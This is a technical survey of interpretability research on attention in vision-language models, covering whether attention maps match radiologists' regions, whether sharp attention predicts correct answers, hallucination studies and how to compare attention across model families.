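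In 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection, the original model's map covered the radiologists' boxes less than it covered any type of control box. Coverage was 0.037 for the radiologists' boxes, 0.042 for shifted boxes, 0.048 for boxes of random size, and 0.052 for distant boxes. Results were similar for both fine-tuned versions and for other groups of layers.

They then hid each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. These drops form a second map of the same X-ray, based on interventions. The table shows the rank correlation between the two maps and the share of each map that lies inside the radiologists' boxes.

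| Model | Rank correlation | Occlusion map inside box | Attention inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

Attention therefore did not indicate which patches mattered. The radiology model LLaVA-RAD was the only one with a positive correlation, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without the image, so there was hardly any effect for its attention to match. Other methods did no better on MedGemma. Rollout, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients while the image changes gradually from a baseline to the original), and attention multiplied by gradients all had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 with the absolute size of the occlusion effect.

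The correlations are too weak and inconsistent to show that the models systematically attend to the wrong places. A correlation of −0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank, and on another collection, VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of about +0.06. Redundancy also affects the occlusion map, because an enlarged heart covers many patches and hiding one leaves the rest visible. The attention map averages over heads and layers and does not remove sinks, which tend to lie in the background. So the audit is good evidence against this common kind of heat map, but it does not test a map from a few selected heads.

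Sadanandan and Behzadan checked that their measures could detect a good map by applying them to Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Both classifiers' maps matched the true regions significantly better than shuffled ones, but the contrast with the VLMs is smaller than the paper suggests. On CheXlocalize, a collection with exact outlines of abnormalities, 20.9% of the map from one classifier, DenseNet, fell inside the outline, compared with 21.4% of MedGemma's attention after fine-tuning. The highest point of DenseNet's map was inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 points above the rate for shuffled outlines. For MedGemma with five fine-tuned layers, the rate using attention multiplied by gradients was 39.7%, 17.1 points above the shuffled rate. The VLMs' failure is therefore clearest in the occlusion test and on PadChest, and less clear on CheXlocalize.

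A separate test shows that the choice of dataset can decide the result. It used CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist that does not expose its attention to the image, and compared the effect of hiding the radiologist's box with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference in the model's preference for its answer was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 with a grey covering and 0.692 with blur. The model's answers on PadChest did not depend much more on the radiologists' boxes than on random regions, so those boxes are a poor standard for judging its maps.

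Xiong, Jin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, keep only the questions for which an intervention confirms that the expert's region affects the model's answer. This makes overlap with the region a better measure of faithfulness, but it excludes the cases in which the model relied on something else.

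## Whether attention predicts correct answers

A sharp attention map centred on the right object does not establish that a model's answer is reliable, although people often trust the answer more when they see one. This is true even if the map is faithful, meaning that it shows which parts of the input the model used. For example, LLaVA could take the colour of a bus from the patches that show the bus and still get the colour wrong.

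### Sharp maps in three models

Mann and colleagues tested the idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They pooled 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE, 90 open-ended prompts, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, for a total of 3,090 items. In each layer, they averaged the answer's attention to the image over all heads and answer tokens and rescaled the resulting map to sum to 1. To measure the map's sharpness, they computed its entropy and, separately, kept the patches with the most attention, up to 30% of the total, and counted the separate regions these formed.

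Neither measure was related to correctness. The correlation was −0.012 for entropy (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the number of regions (−0.034 to 0.036). The intervals have the width expected from 3,090 data points, but three models answering every item would give 9,270, so it is unclear which models' answers these correlations describe. The POPE results are clearer because they are separate for each model. Both measures had an AUC between 0.501 and 0.505 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is close to chance.

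Mann and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer is right. The table compares predictors for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the attention map | 0.504 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 |
| Linear probe on the final hidden state | 0.620 |
| Neural network on the attention maps of all 32 layers | 0.725 |
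| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 |

The attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a viewer could not read it from a heat map. The 0.725 may understate how much they contain, since the network had 18,432 inputs and at most 800 training questions.

The 0.956 also needs some caution because Mann and colleagues attribute it to a linear probe and recommend the last layer for LLaVA, yet their linear probe on the final hidden state reached only 0.620. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) mention a small neural network among the probes, which might explain the gap. They also found that on two other benchmarks, VQA v2 and TextVQA, the probability of the answer predicted correctness better than the probe in three of six comparisons.

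*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* shares all seven of the other paper's authors and reports the same correlations on the same 3,090 items, so it is not a replication. The two papers differ in places. For example, the probe's AUROC for PaliGemma on the open-ended prompts is 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other.

### What the sharpness measures leave out

Both measures ignore where the attention falls, so a visual sink can count as perfect focus. The same can happen with the spatial entropy that Kang and colleagues use.

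The main example in both papers may be such a case. PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although the collar was clearly visible. Its attention map had an entropy of 0.321, which the papers treat as excellent attention to the dog. But an entropy that low requires at least 90% of the attention to be on one patch, even after averaging over heads. This looks more like an attention sink than attention to a whole dog.

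Averaging over heads may hide useful signals too. When Mann and colleagues selected the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variance in correctness for PaliGemma and less than 1% for the other two models. The PaliGemma result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, although choosing the best of several combinations probably inflates it.

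The experiment is thus good evidence that sharpness in an averaged attention map does not indicate a correct answer. Labelled regions are needed to test whether attention to the right object indicates a correct answer.

### How attention can be necessary but uninformative

The masking test described earlier reduced accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues don't report a figure for Qwen2-VL or a control with random patches. But even a large effect from masking would be compatible with zero correlation between attention and correct answers.

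Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether a bus is red or blue. It attends to the bus every time and gets 80 right, but in the other 20 its later layers confuse the colours. Covering the bus forces it to guess, and accuracy falls to about 50%. Attention to the bus is therefore necessary, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.5. Masking doesn't test this kind of prediction because it compares the model's accuracy with and without a region, rather than its attention across questions.

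Sharp attention can also be a good sign for some questions and a bad sign for others. Among the LLaVA answers that Mann and colleagues inspected, about 15% of the wrong ones had attention tightly focused on the relevant object. About 22% of the right ones had scattered attention, at least as wide as an even spread over 90 patches. Most of these right answers were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. If sharp attention helps with objects but not with scenes, the two effects can cancel in a pooled correlation. This cannot explain the POPE results, because every POPE question is about a single object.

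Mann and colleagues attribute many errors to steps after the model has retrieved the visual information. They applied the output layer to each layer's hidden states and tracked the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its closest competitor. At the layer where right and wrong answers differed most, the feed-forward parts contributed 48% to 82% of the growth in this gap. In the dog example, the score of "Yes" rose relative to its competitor's over the first ten layers, but this gain had disappeared by layer 14.

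The paper attributes some differences between the models to "late fusion" in LLaVA and "early fusion" in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. These labels are misleading. The paper's table lists a projector between the vision encoder and the backbone for both LLaVA and PaliGemma, and in both models image and text tokens enter the backbone together at its first layer. Qwen2-VL also encodes the image separately before adding the image tokens to the text sequence. PaliGemma uses a different mask, which lets image and question tokens attend to each other in both directions, but the three models also differ in size, backbone and training.

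The evidence for an effect of fusion is also weak. Disabling five neurons that the probe selected lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 2.0 points on 200 questions, a net loss of four correct answers. In tests of 100 questions each, disabling ten such neurons lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and left Qwen2-VL's unchanged.

### Wrong answers with attention on the evidence

Liu and colleagues used questions for which people had marked the evidence in the image. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, evidence tokens received more relative attention per token than other image tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong. They call this "seeing but not believing". Their examples include a model that refused to answer although the evidence was in the image, and one that connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in text. However, their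 curves are averages over many questions, and a minority with very strong attention could raise the average, so the curves do not show how often a wrong answer came with attention on the evidence.

*R³Sieve* (2026) counts individual answers instead. It tested two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on the 191 questions of V\*. A target counted as covered in a layer under three conditions:

- The 10% of image cells with the most attention cover at least half of the target's box.
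- The box receives at least twice the average attention for its area.
- The image receives at least 1% of all attention.

Most wrong answers met the requirement, even when all of a question's targets had to be covered in the same layer. But each model has 36 layers, any of which could meet it. If a small target had a 10% chance of being covered in each layer and the layers were independent, it would be covered at least once 98% of the time. Real layers resemble each other, so the true chance level is lower, but measuring it would require testing boxes placed elsewhere in the same images.

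The test by Gandikota and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses a fixed set of gaze heads. When the picture strips used all 26 letters, Qwen3-VL-8B named the requested letter correctly 98.0% of the time. In 61% of its errors, it named a letter that was not in the image, for instance reading Q as O. The gaze heads attended to the correct panel in 97.6% of these misreadings, and in 97.9% of all questions in a later run with 21 letters. Because these rates are almost equal, attention to the correct panel could not have predicted the misreadings.

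The wording of a question can also cause an error without shifting the model's attention. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) studies questions about spatial relations that models answer correctly with two options but get wrong when a third is added. The attention maps stayed on the relevant objects. The hidden states also still contained the true relation, which a linear probe identified with an accuracy of 0.998 over four relations, compared with 0.137 for blank images.

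### What highlighting the evidence gains

Liu and colleagues used the attention maps to improve the answers. On 100 examples, they tested how well each layer's average map ranked patches with evidence above the others, and selected the best 10% of layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19, with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 over all layers. For a new question, they averaged the selected layers' maps. To remove isolated sinks, they replaced the value of any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average. They then smoothed the map, darkened the image where attention was low, and asked the model the question again.

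Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models and four benchmarks of documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs. Gains ranged from 3.6 points to 11.1 points, with the largest in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. For the two LLaVA-NeXT and two InternVL3.5 models, the highlighting came from maps made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting their own attention took too much memory, so their gains do not show that they attended to the evidence themselves. The other four models used maps from their own families and gained 5.5 points on average, so the overall figure doesn't depend on the borrowed maps.

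The second prompt also told the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted part. On tasks that require copying text from a document, this instruction alone might raise exact-match accuracy. In a separate test, using all the layers instead of the selected ones lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, so the quality of the map matters. Testing the same prompt with a randomly placed highlight would show how much it matters.

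*Encoded but Unused* (2026) leaves the image unchanged and raises the attention scores of the object's tokens by a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, their weights grow by a factor of about 7.4 before rescaling, so an object with 2% of the attention ends up with 13%. This corrected some wrong answers. A larger $\alpha$ corrected more but risked making correct answers wrong. The method requires the object's location, so it can show that more attention to the object would have helped, but it cannot predict errors.

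### Attention on irrelevant regions

Other studies attribute errors to misplaced attention. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* reports that on POPE questions, the relevant object's region received 13.1% of the attention among image patches when the answer was right and 4.2% when it was wrong.

The study measured attention between image tokens in the backbone, not from the answer to the image, so it does not directly contradict the studies above. Object size could also produce the difference. Even if all patches attended to each other evenly, a larger object would account for a larger share of attention, and larger objects are easier to recognise. Dividing each share by the object's area would remove this effect. About half of POPE's questions ask about absent objects, which have no region. If the study counted these as zero, the averages would also depend on how many of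 the wrong answers concerned absent objects.

Some misplaced attention, such as the concentration along the image border described earlier, may occur with both right and wrong answers. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* also cites work in which LLaVA favoured the lower part of the image. Such patterns can lower overall accuracy, but a pattern that is equally strong for every question cannot predict which answers are wrong.

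*DICA* (2026) distinguishes two failures that can both occur during reasoning. Attention can suddenly scatter or move to an irrelevant region, and the model can rely less on the visual evidence. A single attention score would miss one of these failures, so *DICA* monitors each with its own indicator.

### Reasoning that contradicts the attended region

A model can also attend to the right object while its reasoning treats it as something else. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) uses questions that falsely assume an absent object is in the picture. Accuracy averaged 72.8% when the absent object did not resemble anything visible, but 43.5% when it could be confused with a visible object. In 50 pairs of questions matched by image, attention per token to the visible lookalike was 93.1% of the comparison level during reasoning that followed the false premise, and 17.4% above the comparison level during the answer.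 A heat map would show a clear focus on a real object even though the question was about an absent one.

A model's reasoning text can also pull its answer away from the image. In an example from *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a question asks for a direction from the viewpoint of a sitting person. The model's reasoning repeats the word "left", and its final answer follows that word instead of the person's viewpoint. Moving attention at the answer step to the person and nearby objects changed the answer to the one the image supports, although the reasoning text stayed the same. This single example shows that such errors occur, but not how common they are.

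### Models that claim to look again

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "Wait, let me check the image again". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they then use the image. A model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then added a sentence of this kind to its reasoning, replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer, and let the model continue. They tested 15 models on 800 image pairs, mostly from mathematics benchmarks. In a second version, the request to check the image again came in a user's message.

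The table gives the results for four models. The attention columns show the average share of attention on the image during the next 100 tokens, across the four layers that Shi and colleagues list. The values are presumably percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without swap | Swap, model's own sentence | Swap, user's request | Image attention, own sentence | Image attention, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
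| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

All 15 models lost accuracy after the swap. Models trained for long reasoning usually lost more than the ordinary versions, although the gap was small for OpenVLThinker-7B, which lost 21.8 points against 19.3 for the model it is based on. The added sentence does not explain the failure, since accuracy was about the same or lower when the researchers swapped the image at a point where the model had written such a sentence itself.

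Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of questions correctly when the researchers kept none of its earlier reasoning, and its accuracy fell steadily to 34.1% as they kept more. The models could therefore read the new image but followed their own text when it conflicted with the image.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to weak attention to the image. They describe the increase after a model's own sentence as negligible, but in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking attention nearly doubled in the last of the four layers, from 2.54 to 4.98. In Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, attention was about 20% higher after the user's request than after the model's own sentence, while accuracy was 51 points higher. Total attention in these layers is unlikely to explain such a large difference in accuracy. A new message also ends the earlier chain of reasoning and makes the model start a new answer, which may matter more.

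There is causal evidence that attention accounts for part of the failure. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens in every head and layer raised accuracy after a swap from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version. Both models still scored well below their accuracy without a swap.

Two other studies also found that reasoning models attend less to the image as they reason. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking attended increasingly to its own reasoning and less to the image. When the researchers removed essential information from the images, models wrote more reflective statements but seldom declined to answer. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) links longer reasoning to fading attention to the image but reports that attention maps are accurate when this attention peaks. A sharp map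 from one of those peaks is weak evidence about the steps that follow.

### Why the findings conflict

Two studies of LLaVA-1.5-7B disagree about whether total attention to the image predicts hallucinations, such as objects that a model mentions but that are not in the image. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compares 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples and finds that a general drop in image attention does not explain the hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) finds that image attention predicts which objects in a caption are hallucinated.

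The first study averages attention weights over all heads and layers and over a window of tokens. The second measures scores before the softmax, in each layer, at the word that names the object. An average over a window can hide a drop at one word, and scores can change without changing the weights. Word position may also matter. Image attention tends to fall as a caption grows. If hallucinated objects tend to appear late, attention would predict them even if it didn't help cause them. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position would remove the effect of position.

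Results on the sharpness of attention also conflict. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) finds concentrated attention for correct words and dispersed attention for hallucinated ones. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports the same pattern in the middle layers of reasoning models, along with less total attention to the image for hallucinated words. Mann and colleagues found no relation, but they studied whole answers, and most of their questions were about existence, counting or spatial relations. The type of error may matter, since a model that invents a potted plant in a caption may have no plant-like region to attend to, while one that wrongly denies that a chair is present can still attend to the chair.

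A difference between group averages can also be real but of little use for prediction. Suppose the entropy of attention has the same spread for correct and hallucinated words, and the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 words in each group, the difference would be highly significant. But if both distributions are normal, the AUROC would be only 0.56.

The content of the attended tokens may be more informative than the amount of attention they get. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) applies the output layer to the hidden states of the image regions a model attends to when naming an object. These states decode to the object's name when the object is real, but not when it is hallucinated. Masking the regions eliminated some hallucinations. In other cases, attention moved to different regions and the model still named the object, which suggests that the image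 was not the source of the error.

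## Comparing text-only models, vision-language models and model families

Many of the conflicting results about attention come from different models, and two released models almost never differ in only one respect. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, have different backbones, vision encoders, layer counts, numbers of image tokens, prompt formats and training data. If one of them attends less to the image, any of these differences could be the reason. Even a VLM and the language model it was built from differ in more than the ability to take images. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) describes how the second stage of multimodal training usually updates the language model's weights using a dataset of instructions. The model's attention heads can therefore change because of the images, the instructions or the extra training.

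### What each design isolates

The table ranks four kinds of comparison, starting with the one that isolates the most.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One VLM with different inputs | All the weights | The image, or the form in which the content arrives |
| A backbone before and after visual training | The backbone's architecture and starting weights | Everything in the later training |
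| One vision encoder with two backbones | The encoder | The backbone, its earlier training and usually the joint training |
| Unrelated models | The questions, at best | Nearly everything else |

Removing the image from a VLM's prompt also shortens the prompt, so a blank image or an equivalent text makes a better control. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses five question-answering tasks, each with one version about an image and another about a text with analogous content. All prompts for a task follow a template that puts the same type of token at each position, so the researchers can compare matching positions across prompts. They also check that the models do well on each task, since a model that fails at one version may be guessing and attend differently as a result. Replacing a photograph with a caption is easier but less exact, because a caption leaves out much of what the photograph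 shows.

Separating the effect of visual training from the effect of the image requires three runs: the original language model on the text, the VLM on the same text, and the VLM on the text with the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) compares attention head by head between the first and third, so any difference could come from the training, the image or both. The second run would separate them because it differs from the first only in training and from the third only in the image.

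Comparing such a pair head by head makes sense because the VLM inherits the numbering of its heads. This fits the strong agreement within families that Bi and colleagues found. However, they measure similarity as the cosine between attention patterns, so attention sinks can make two heads seem more similar than they are. Suppose both heads put 0.8 of their attention on the first token, and one puts the other 0.2 on "bus" while the other puts it on "red". Their cosine is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, but it falls to 0 if the first token is excluded.

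The two InternVL models that share an encoder but have very different visual sinks are an example of the third design. The ten VLMs in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* come from four families, so the differences between them are hard to explain. But a pattern that appears across unrelated models is less likely to depend on one model's training.

### A captioning model and DistilGPT-2

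*How Vision Affects Language* (Ilinykh and Dobnik, 2021), an early study, shows how hard it is to attribute a difference between models to vision. It compares an image-captioning transformer with DistilGPT-2, a small text-only language model. The captioning model's decoder has six layers with eight heads each for attention between the words of the caption, and separate cross-attention to 36 objects detected in the image. DistilGPT-2 has six layers with 12 heads each. Ilinykh and Dobnik ran DistilGPT-2 on the captions that the captioning model had generated, so both models processed the same words.

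The captioning model's word-to-word attention focused on nouns, while words in DistilGPT-2 mostly attended to their neighbours. Ilinykh and Dobnik argue that the captioning model's attention contains semantic knowledge from images. This is plausible because, from the second layer on, cross-attention in the layer below has already added image information to the word vectors. But the difference could also come from the training text, since the captioning model was trained on captions, which mostly name objects, and DistilGPT-2 was trained on web text. Training a text-only model on the same captions would test whether the preference for nouns requires images.

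Some of the preference for nouns may only reflect how common they are. Of the captioning model's 48 heads, 33 put more than 30% of their attention on nouns and 17 put more than 40% there. In "a man sitting at a table with a laptop", a head that spread its attention evenly over the words so far would put an average of 28% on nouns, so the 17 heads above 40% are better evidence of a preference than the 33 above 30%.

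The two models also differ in their attention sinks. Ilinykh and Dobnik left the first token out of their more detailed heat maps of DistilGPT-2 because it always drew very strong attention. The captioning model's start token received only about 26% of the attention. With these tokens removed, the heat maps show a much larger share of the captioning model's attention than of DistilGPT-2's.

### Visual training and text retrieval

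Later comparisons of backbones before and after visual training are more controlled. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) first tested three released pairs of Qwen models on a text-only task. The prompt lists which food each person likes and which city each person lives in, followed by a question such as "Where does the person who likes oranges live?" Accuracy is averaged over lists of different lengths.

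| Generation | Text-only model | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

With standard errors of 1.4 to 2.0 points, Qwen2 shows no detectable difference, but Qwen3 shows a clear one. The Qwen3 pair is Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which may also differ in their instruction training.

To look for a cause, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small transformer with 12 layers of four heads on a similar task. A prompt might describe a red circle and a green triangle, assign item A to the circle and item B to the triangle, and ask which item is green. The training prompts contained at most eight objects. On longer prompts, with up to 32 objects, the text-only model's accuracy averaged 37.2%. They then trained it further with images in place of the descriptions, and then on more text. Its accuracy on the same text task rose to 69.5%.

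The two models solved the task differently. The text-only model matches "green" in the question to "green" in the description and copies its position, which is second. Separately, it matches "triangle" in the list of items to "triangle" in the description, and copies the same position to the listed "triangle" and then to item B. It then picks the item whose position matches that of the colour. One version of the image-trained model first copies the colour to "triangle" in the description from the word before it. It then copies "green" from there to "triangle" in the list and then to item B, and picks the item marked green. This method does not involve counting, so it should work better on longer lists.

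Attention knockout between pairs of tokens supports this account. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for one run of each model.

| Blocked attention | Text-only model | Image-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape in description to its colour | 0 | 88 |
| Colour in question to colour in description | 84 | 12 |
| Shape in list to shape in description | 81 | 87 |
| Item to the shape it belongs to | 81 | 93 |
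| Answer position to item | 98 | 99 |
| Answer position to colour in question | 86 | 89 |

Both models depend on attention from a shape in the list to the same shape in the description, but this attention transfers different information in each. In the text-only model, a linear probe on the shape in the list could read the position in the description with an accuracy above 90% from the third layer on, but almost never the colour. In the image-trained model, a probe could read the colour with an accuracy of 97% by the fourth layer, while accuracy for the position stayed near chance. An attention map could therefore look the same in both models even though the information transferred is different.

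It is less certain that images caused the change. An image adds many tokens, so Buzeta and colleagues tested whether the model had just become used to longer sequences. They inserted 100 tokens that the model could not attend to between the objects in the text, and continued training. This alone raised accuracy from 37.2% to 57.5%. According to the paper's appendix, image training started from the model trained this way, so the 69.5% accuracy after image training should be compared with 57.5%. The 12-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, and they are not fully independent because the 11 image-trained runs came from four starting models.

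A second round of noise training raised the image-trained model to 83.6%, 26 points above the noise-trained text model. This is much stronger evidence that the added stages helped. However, those stages also included a text task, before the image training, in which the model was trained to name the shape that goes with a colour, or the reverse. That task could itself teach it to bind the two. A text-only model trained through all the same stages, with descriptions in place of the images, would provide the missing control.

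The change of method was at least consistent. All the text-only models relied on position and all the image-trained ones on content, while noise training alone left the model relying mostly on position. The released Qwen models point in the same direction. Buzeta and colleagues measured the ratio of content-based to position-based retrieval, which was higher in the VLM in every pair:

- Qwen2: 1.38 before visual training and 1.50 after.
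- Qwen2.5: 1.22 and 1.28.
- Qwen3: 1.82 and 2.46.

The first two increases are small compared with the differences between generations, and the ratios have no error bars.

### In-context learning in seven VLMs

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* compares seven VLMs from four architectures on image captioning. The prompt contains example images with captions, followed by a new image to describe. For five of the models, the researchers also measured attention in each layer.

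In four of the five models, attention per image token was highest in the early layers, fell sharply and partly recovered in the middle layers. In InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, it was lowest in the early layers and rose with depth. The researchers suggest this is because InstructBLIP was the only model of the five whose language model stayed frozen during visual training. But InstructBLIP also condenses each image into far fewer tokens than LLaVA-1.5 uses, so freezing is only one possible reason. Training the same model with and without a frozen language model would test whether freezing causes the difference.

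The researchers rescaled each curve to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, so the curves can show differences only in shape. A model whose average weight per image token varies between 0.0010 and 0.0011 would have a curve spanning the same 0-to-1 range as one whose weight varies between 0.0001 and 0.01.

The most informative comparison is between Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning. Tuning improved its captions when the prompt contained no examples, but with examples its score on CIDEr-D, a measure of agreement with human captions, dropped by about 20 points. The untuned model attended to the example captions in its middle and final layers, while the tuned one seemed not to attend to the middle of the prompt after the first layer. The lower score is consistent with this change in attention, but the researchers did not intervene on attention to test whether one caused the other.

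When black images replaced the example images, most models wrote captions of about the same quality, and the distribution of attention hardly changed. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B concentrated its attention on images, yet it did better on two of the three datasets when the example images were black. A model may therefore attend more to images than another does without getting anything useful from them.

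The study also attributes better use of examples to training on documents that mix images and text. Its comparison of the two LLaVA models is weak evidence for this. LLaVA-1.5, which trained on single image-text pairs, scored zero with eight or more examples, while LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave remained stable. But eight examples and the new image require 5,184 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, which exceeds its backbone's 4,096-token limit, so prompt length could explain the zero. The two models also have different backbones.

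### Reading and generating images

Comparing two tasks within one model avoids differences in architecture and weights. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* examines VILA-U, which uses a single backbone to describe images and to generate them token by token. When VILA-U described images, about 30% of attention went to image tokens in the first layer, but less than 10% in the middle and late layers. When it generated images, the image tokens it had already produced received roughly 30% to 60% of attention in both early and late layers. The pattern was the same in a smaller version with a 3-billion-parameter backbone.

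But image tokens are input when the model describes an image and output when it generates one. In the description task, the instruction and the output so far received more than 80% of attention in the deeper layers. Late layers in both tasks may simply attend strongly to what the model has just produced, whether text or image. Comparing text and image tokens in the same role, either both as input or both as output, would separate the effect of a token's role from that of its type.

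The researchers also tested what each task needs. For description, they trained a version that stopped updating the image tokens from layer to layer but still let the text attend to them. Accuracy on GQA fell only from 52.9% to 49.9%. For generation, preventing tokens from attending to image tokens in one middle layer clearly reduced image quality. These results measure different kinds of dependence, because only the second change blocked attention to the image tokens. The first result therefore does not show that the late layers can work without attention to the image.

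### Architectural differences between text-only models

Two VLMs can also differ in their attention for reasons that have nothing to do with images. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained OlmPool, a set of 26 text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had the same data, tokenizer and training schedule but differed in a few choices that developers of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families have made. One of these is query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys before the model computes their scores. In the version that treats each head separately, a query becomes

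$$\hat q = \frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d_h}\sum_{m=1}^{d_h} q_m^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a set of learned factors, and keys get the same treatment. If all the factors were 1, both vectors would have length $\sqrt{d_h}$, and no score could exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$, or about 11.3 for a head dimension of 128. Learned factors can raise this limit, but the length of a particular token's key no longer affects its score as it otherwise would.

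Bertsch and colleagues measured attention on 100 long documents. Models with and without query-key normalisation formed separate groups in attention entropy and in the share of attention on the first 100 visible tokens, which the researchers used to measure the attention sink. Models with the normalisation had weaker sinks. Among the models without it, those with sliding windows in some layers also had weaker sinks in the layers that attend to the whole text.

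The direction of the entropy difference is unclear. According to the paper's heading, query-key normalisation lowers entropy, but the earlier study cited in the same paragraph found that it raises entropy. The sink measure also depends on position, since evenly spread attention would put 10% on the first 100 tokens at position 1,000 but 0.3% at position 32,000. Neither problem affects the main finding that the groups differ. All of these models are text-only.

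Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use query-key normalisation, while Llama 3 and the backbone of LLaVA-1.5 do not. One VLM could therefore have a higher image share than another only because its text sink is weaker, and that weakness may result from a choice the developers made before visual training.

Random starting weights add further variation. Bertsch and colleagues trained four pairs of models, with the models in each pair differing only in their starting weights. On long-context tests, the difference within a pair averaged 7.7% of the range of scores across the 26 models and reached 17%. They do not report this figure for attention statistics. Most VLMs have only one released training run, so an analyst cannot tell how much of a small difference between two VLMs would disappear if the developers retrained both.

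### A comparison from start to finish

An analyst could test whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends more closely than LLaVA-1.5-7B to the object in a question. Because the models are unrelated, the comparison can establish a difference but not its cause. Neither backbone uses query-key normalisation, so that does not complicate the comparison.

The analyst collects 200 photographs with one bus each and asks LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL "What colour is the bus?" To match the content, she keeps only photographs for which both models answer correctly but fail when the image is blank. To match the number of image tokens, she gives Qwen2.5-VL images of 672 by 672 pixels, for which it produces 576 tokens, the same as LLaVA-1.5. She reduces each photograph to 336 by 336 pixels before enlarging it for Qwen2.5-VL, so both models get the same amount of detail.

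LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28, so the analyst expresses depth as a fraction. Layer 16 in the first corresponds to layer 14 in the second. Buzeta and colleagues found the strongest effect on retrieval at layer 22 in the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 pairs and layer 28 in the Qwen3 pair, but these layers are at nearly the same relative depth, 79% and 78%. Fractions are still only approximate. Among small text-only models that differed only in their random starting weights, the same mechanism first appeared in layer 5 of one and layer 11 of another. The analyst therefore plots every layer and averages over a broad band, here the middle third, which she chooses using other photographs.

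The table shows invented results for attention from the question tokens in that band.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text sink's share of all attention | 50% | 75% |
| Image's share of all attention | 20% | 8% |
| Image's share without the text sink | 40% | 32% |
| Visual sinks' share of in-image attention | 25% | 5% |
| Bus's share of the remaining in-image attention | 24% | 30% |
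| The same, as a multiple of the bus's share of the image tokens | 2.4 | 3.0 |

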